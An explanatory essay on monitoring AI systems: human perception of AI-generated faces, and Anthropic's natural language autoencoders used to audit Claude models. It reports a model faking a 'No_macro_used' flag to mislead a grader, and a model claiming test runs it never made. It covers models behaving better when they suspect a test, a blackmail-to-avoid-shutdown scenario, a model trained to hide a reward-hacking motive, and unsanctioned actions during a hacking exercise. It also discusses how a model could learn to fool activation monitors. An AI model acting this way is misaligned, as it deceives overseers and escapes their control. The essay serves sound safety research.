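People might know more than their answers reveal, so researchers have looked for signs of that knowledge in other behavior. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) asked 54 people to rate the attractiveness of 32 faces, half of them AI-generated. The participants then saw pairs of faces and picked the one in each pair that they had seen before. Finally, they classified the 32 original faces as human or AI-generated.

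In the memory task, participants picked the right face 72.9 percent of the time when it was AI-generated and 66.6 percent when it was real. They correctly classified about 65 percent of the faces of each kind as AI-generated or real, better than in most earlier studies, perhaps because they had already seen each face twice. Success at the memory task was unrelated to success at classification, and confidence was unrelated to accuracy. When asked how they had decided, 67 percent mentioned skin texture or other surface details, and 44 percent mentioned a gut feeling or emotional reaction.

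The detailed figures suggest that people tended to choose the AI face in a mixed pair whether or not they had seen it, which is a simpler explanation for the memory result than hidden knowledge about AI faces. People were right 65.5 percent of the time when both faces in a pair were AI-generated and 74.8 percent when both were real. AI faces had an advantage only in mixed pairs, where people were right 79.8 percent of the time if they had seen the AI face and 58.2 percent if they had seen the real one. Sulimani and colleagues also used the same photographs throughout, so participants may have remembered the pictures rather than the faces.

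Eye movements have revealed little about whether people are looking at real or AI-generated content. In *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes* (2026), 40 people identified AI-generated videos with 66.4 percent accuracy, but their gaze hardly differed between real and generated videos and depended more on which ones they believed were real. When they were trying to detect generated videos, their pupils were larger for those videos, but the researchers hadn't controlled the videos' brightness, which also affects pupil size. In *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies and found no gaze pattern that held across different kinds of content. Realistic fakes remained hard to identify even when people inspected them closely. An overseer therefore can't expect eye tracking to reveal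 a suspicion that the viewer doesn't report.

Brain recordings have been more successful. Moshel, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Are you for real?*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) while 22 people watched rapid sequences of images. A computer program trained on these recordings could use new ones to classify, better than chance, whether a person was looking at a real face or a realistic fake. A separate group who judged the same faces online tended to call the real ones fake and the fake ones real. Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026), in *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, found that real and AI-generated faces produced different brain responses within about a fifth of a second, although another group had identified only 33 percent of the AI faces.

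Generated faces differ from real ones in other ways, such as being closer to average, and the brain may respond to those differences, so these results don't prove that it can tell which faces are fake. Moshel and colleagues' computer also had an advantage over the people because it learned from recordings with the correct labels. The recordings better support the idea that people take in useful differences without knowing what they mean. Viewers of activations could be in the same position until someone tells them which displays came from failures.

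### Is judgment without a rule harder to fool?

Anyone who knows the rule a viewer follows knows what to avoid. Gray and colleagues' checklist, for example, will stop working once image generators stop drawing middle teeth. No one has a similar checklist for the radiologists' first impression, because researchers still don't know which features produce it. They have found that breast density doesn't explain it and that it doesn't require comparing the two breasts.

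A first impression may also contain information that a monitor lacks. In the second experiment of their 2021 study, Gandomkar and colleagues averaged the half-second ratings of 53 radiologists and combined them with the score of a deep-learning system for detecting breast cancer. The AUC was 0.76 for the ratings alone, 0.79 for the system alone, and 0.88 for the two combined. The test included only 20 cancers, so these figures are uncertain. If a similar result held for activations, a model that had adapted to a monitor might still look wrong to experienced viewers. But nobody had optimized these mammograms to look normal. In the study of altered mammograms, which had been optimized to look normal, radiologists missed about half of the altered images.

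The strongest evidence on the other side is that image generators learned to produce convincing faces even though nobody can write down everything that makes a face look real. Many of these generators are generative adversarial networks, which train one network to make images and another to tell those images from real photographs. This training needs examples of real faces, but no rules or human judgments. In the same way, training that pushed a model's activations toward their ordinary range could make displays of them look normal to viewers, even if nobody understood how those viewers judged what was normal. The model would have a harder task than a face generator, though, because it would also have to use those activations for whatever it was hiding.

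Someone with access to viewers' verdicts could also train a surrogate model to imitate their judgment, using only the displays and the ratings people gave them, not their reasons. Each verdict carries little information, so training is slow, but brain recordings could provide more. *Realness of face images can be decoded from non-linear modulation of EEG* (Chen, Stephani and colleagues, 2024) suggests using EEG as feedback to improve computer-generated images even when viewers can barely tell the difference. The same technique could help someone optimize an image against reactions that viewers aren't aware of.

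Differences between viewers give some protection, since a display that looks normal to one person may bother another. But radiologists also disagreed with their own earlier ratings, so some of the difference between viewers is noise. Noise doesn't stop an optimizer from finding displays that most people accept, and the errors radiologists shared suggest that such displays would exist.

Judgment that people can't put into words is also hard to repair. When a probe fails, developers can examine its weights, fit it to new examples and measure the improvement. A viewer who relies on a feeling can't say which cue has stopped working, and may feel as confident as before. Colleagues can't check the viewer's reasoning either, which makes it hard to halt an important deployment based on one person's unease.

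The lack of a written rule therefore protects mainly against someone who has to infer from a limited number of verdicts what viewers look for. It protects much less against training that imitates normal activations, or against a good surrogate for the viewers.

### When bad cases are rare

Even if nobody is trying to fool them, viewers with a d′ of 1 would struggle with a live stream. In most of these experiments at least half of the images were abnormal or synthetic, while a deployed model might misbehave once in a thousand cases. Suppose viewers judge 100,000 displays, of which 100 show a real problem. With a neutral threshold, where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate, they flag 69.1 percent of the bad cases and 30.9 percent of the harmless ones:

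hits = 0.691 × 100 ≈ 69

false alarms = 0.309 × 99,900 ≈ 30,800

Only about one flag in 450 is then a real problem. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, checking them all takes more than 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one person.

Viewers could raise their threshold, or they could become more sensitive. The table compares the neutral threshold with one at which viewers flag only 1 percent of harmless displays. It also includes a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5, which radiologists reached when they could examine chest X-rays freely. The figures assume that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for good and bad cases.

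| Sensitivity | Threshold | Problems caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Flags per real problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | Neutral | 69 | 30,800 | 447 |
| d′ = 1 | Strict | 9 | 1,000 | 109 |
| d′ = 2.5 | Neutral | 89 | 10,600 | 119 |
| d′ = 2.5 | Strict | 57 | 1,000 | 19 |

With a d′ of 1, a strict threshold keeps false alarms manageable but misses 91 of the 100 problems. Greater sensitivity helps much more, but in the radiology studies it came from examining the image carefully, which takes longer than a glance.

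First impressions would be more useful after another check had removed most of the harmless cases. Suppose a monitor narrows the 100,000 cases down to 1,000 that include 50 of the 100 real problems. Viewers with a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold would catch about 35 of those 50 and raise about 290 false alarms, so roughly one in nine of the cases they flagged would be a real problem. This assumes that the cases the monitor passes on are no harder for people to judge than the rest. The viewers would not see the 50 problems that the monitor missed, which might include cases from a model that had learned to evade it. To catch some of those, an overseer would have to send viewers a random sample of the cases the monitor had not passed on.

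## How readable displays have been used to audit working models

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders turn a model's activations into written descriptions that people can follow without special training. The company has used them to audit several Claude models before release. The descriptions have helped find real problems, but they also contain false statements, and so far AI systems have done most of the reading.

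### From an activation to words and back

A natural language autoencoder uses three copies of one language model. The first, the target, stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt in which an activation from the target replaces one token, and it writes four or five short passages about what the activation represents. The third, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from those passages alone.

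Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result by how close the reconstruction comes:

score = 1 − E / E_mean

E is the average squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations. E_mean is the same measure for a reconstructor that always produces the average activation, regardless of the text. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. If E_mean is 0.50 and E is 0.15, the score is 0.70.

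The reconstructor learns by regression to reproduce the original activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the reconstruction's accuracy as its reward. Neither objective rewards true or readable descriptions, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the reward kept rising.

To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote of ordinary text. This alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. But Opus 4.5 saw only the text, not the activations, and was told to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating plausible guesses about a model's thoughts, and the researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases.

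### What a good score doesn't guarantee

Suppose a description is right that a text is about Korean history but wrong that it names a certain king. The reconstructor can rely on the topic and give the king little weight, so the score stays high. An omission can have just as little effect on the score. If the difference between honest and deceptive answers accounts for 1 percent of the variation in the activations, leaving it out of the description lowers the score by only about 0.01.

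The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it can also add inferences that aren't in the activation. A linear probe is too simple to do this.

The false statements are easy to find when they concern the text the target was reading. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check statements about the text and found that a substantial share were false, and that this share stayed about the same throughout training. Statements about the general topic were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true.

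The researchers read the descriptions for repeated themes, which seems sensible. But their checks cover only statements about the text. Statements about what the model was planning or suspecting can't be compared with an original, and nobody knows whether their error rate is similar.

The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code that hides the real information in the order or choice of words. A human reader would then see a harmless description while the reconstructor used the hidden information. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. Cutting descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but that also removes ordinary content. This is good evidence against a private code in these versions,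 though the researchers expect that enough further training would produce one.

### What the descriptions revealed

Some early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model wrote anything in that language. In the Russian case, these references appeared even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. They searched the training data and found such examples.

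Another case shows how easily a viewer could misread a description. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some descriptions referred to deception, which would alarm anyone watching live. But they did so only at the token where the model gave its answer, and the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not planned to deceive. A separate method that traces which internal features influence an answer showed that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on its own result.

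The most worrying case came from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The descriptions presented this as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned a grader.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so auditors want to know when a model suspects one. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for suspicion that models don't write down. They took 50 random tokens from each of a model's responses and had the verbalizer describe the activations at those tokens. They counted a response as showing suspicion if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. An automated grader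 judged the descriptions, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs 16 percent of the time that the model suspected it was being tested, although the model never wrote this. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, the figure was 26 percent. It was under 1 percent for real claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. In a sample of 50 internal coding sessions, the grader flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.

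These percentages depend heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample. If signs of suspicion were scattered independently, a rate of 16 percent with 50 tokens would mean that about one in 290 descriptions contained such a sign. Sampling ten tokens would then have given a rate of about 3 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare tests or conditions.

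Used that way, the figures changed as expected. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one. They also directly strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal of being tested, and the rate rose or fell to match on all six evaluations they tried.

The descriptions clearly failed in one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The model's own text mentioned suspicion more often than the descriptions did. Sparse sampling explains part of the gap, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion didn't mention it. The display looked normal while the model was writing what the auditors were looking for. They noticed only because the suspicion appeared in the text, and nothing would have revealed it if the model had left it unstated.

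### Checking a reading by intervention

If a description is right about what drives a model's behavior, changing that part of the activation should change the behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyming couplet that Opus 4.6 normally ended with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They edited it to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though only about half of the attempts worked cleanly.

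A second experiment is more convincing because the edit didn't contain the answer the researchers hoped for. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. But the behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

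The same idea helped in an earlier audit that didn't use written descriptions. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, describes 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 didn't misbehave in any of them, but in more than 80 percent it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that also tested the model, couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

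Anthropic's researchers chose 14 directions in the activations that seemed related to recognizing a test. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". They computed the other four from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then weakened one direction at a time by subtracting a multiple of it from the activations at every token, and ran the scenarios again. They did the same on two other tests, which the table includes.

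| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, before | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, after the most effective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the invented temptations, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also increased misaligned actions, but many had little or no effect. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features with equal strength and saw no misaligned actions, so the increase wasn't just the result of disturbing the model.

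An auditor who looked only at the outputs would have seen a perfect record on all three tests. The intervention showed that part of the good behavior on two of them depended on recognizing the test. Most of it probably didn't, since the older Claude Sonnet 4, without suppression, misbehaved in about 11 percent of the invented temptations and over 40 percent of the sabotage scenarios. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, which sometimes raised its misbehavior rate on the invented temptations above Sonnet 4's.

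The intervention may have changed more than the model's ability to recognize a test. A direction might combine recognizing a test with a tendency to behave ethically, although the prompt pairs didn't mention good or bad conduct. The suppression may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the altered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual even when Claude misbehaves.

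### Newer audits and their readers

For later models, Anthropic has used AI to do much of the reading. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an investigator based on Claude that reads transcripts using a natural language autoencoder. The investigator looks for places where the activations seem to differ from what the model wrote. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the groups.

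In one transcript, the model wrote a new computer opponent for a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run code. The descriptions at those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which suggests that the model represented the claim as false. In other transcripts, the model seemed to have chosen a harmful action before it wrote out its reasoning about whether to take it. Anthropic judged that none of the findings indicated significant misalignment.

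The audits rely on AI because the descriptions take so long to read. Each is about 500 tokens long, so the 50 descriptions sampled from a single response total roughly 19,000 words, which would take a person more than an hour to read. These audits are therefore weak evidence about human viewers. A person who reviews a group of findings depends on the verbalizer to describe the activation, on the investigator to notice the description, and on the grouping to preserve what matters.

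Cost also limits training pressure for now. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to describe every token while a large model trains. But Anthropic is working to make the method cheaper, and a developer could already reward a model based on a small sample of descriptions. Auditors who rely on the display will therefore need a rule against using the descriptions to reward models.

Recent audits report more signs that models recognize tests. Anthropic found that it could largely distinguish evaluations from real use by Claude Sonnet 5's activations, with modest effects on behavior so far. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. These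 figures use a different measure from the 16 and 26 percent for Opus 4.6, so they don't show how much awareness grew between Opus 4.6 and the Mythos models.

As cheema objects, the 43 percent figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A quick outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when one line was added saying the task was part of a benchmark, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative and comes from one task, but anyone can repeat this kind of check without access to activations.

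### A hidden motive with a known answer

Researchers auditing a working model don't know all of its problems, but they can plant a known one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. Its training data included invented documents about 52 such flaws. The model learned to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why.

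An AI investigator then questioned this model to find the motive behind its odd habits. It succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when it used a natural language autoencoder without access to the training data, according to Anthropic. It succeeded in less than 3 percent with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions that linked this to known flaws in reward models.

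The improvement is real, but an investigator that fails at least 85 percent of the time can't clear a model. Repeating the audit would help. If each attempt succeeded independently 13 percent of the time, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 75 percent of the time. But the auditors would still have to tell the correct reports from the wrong ones.

The test was also easier than a real audit because the researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model flaws. An autoencoder trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network revealed individual habits but not the motive behind them. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and if they chose the wrong one, they would see only quirks that seemed harmless.

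### Estimating what looked normal

Auditors can't tell what fraction of problems a display reveals by counting the problems they find with it, even if they find many. If they find ten, they probably missed about one if the display reveals 90 percent of problems, but about 90 if it reveals 10 percent.

The choice of transcripts makes this worse, because the investigator for Mythos 5.1 mostly read transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged. It would rarely have received a run with harmless outputs and alarming activations, which is the case where an overseer most needs a display. The activations also came from an early version of the model, not the one Anthropic released. The system card warns that a sufficiently clever model might fool the assessment.

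Problems can also surface outside the audit. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos 5 before release and reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions while internally aware that they were transgressive. The UK AI Security Institute later gave the model a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The incident shows that an audit can identify a tendency without revealing how often it will cause harm. It doesn't prove that the display missed anything, since the audit may not have included a comparable situation.

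Outsiders have limited means to check the record. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions.

Auditors can plant known problems in a model to estimate what share of problems the display reveals. If they find 12 of 20 planted problems, the estimate is 60 percent. Finding 10 real problems would then suggest that about 17 exist, seven of them unnoticed. Small tests give imprecise estimates, though, and even auditors who found all 20 planted problems could have a true detection rate as low as 86 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

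A second check can give a rough estimate of how many problems the display misses, without anyone planting problems in the model. Suppose the display reveals 12 problems, hidden tests reveal 10, and six appear on both lists. The display caught six of the 10 problems that the tests found, or 60 percent. If it caught the same share of all problems, the total is probably about 20. The two lists contain 16 different problems, so both checks probably missed about four. If the same problems tend to escape both checks, the true total is higher.

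The planted problems also have to resemble the real ones. The altered Haiku model had learned its motive from documents that described it in plain English, so the verbalizer could put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether their method would detect something that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior. Although the Haiku model had learned to conceal its motive in its answers, nobody had trained it to look normal on a display. To measure the risk that a model would learn to look normal, researchers would have to plant problems in models whose training depended partly on what the display showed, and give auditors no hint about which layer to read.
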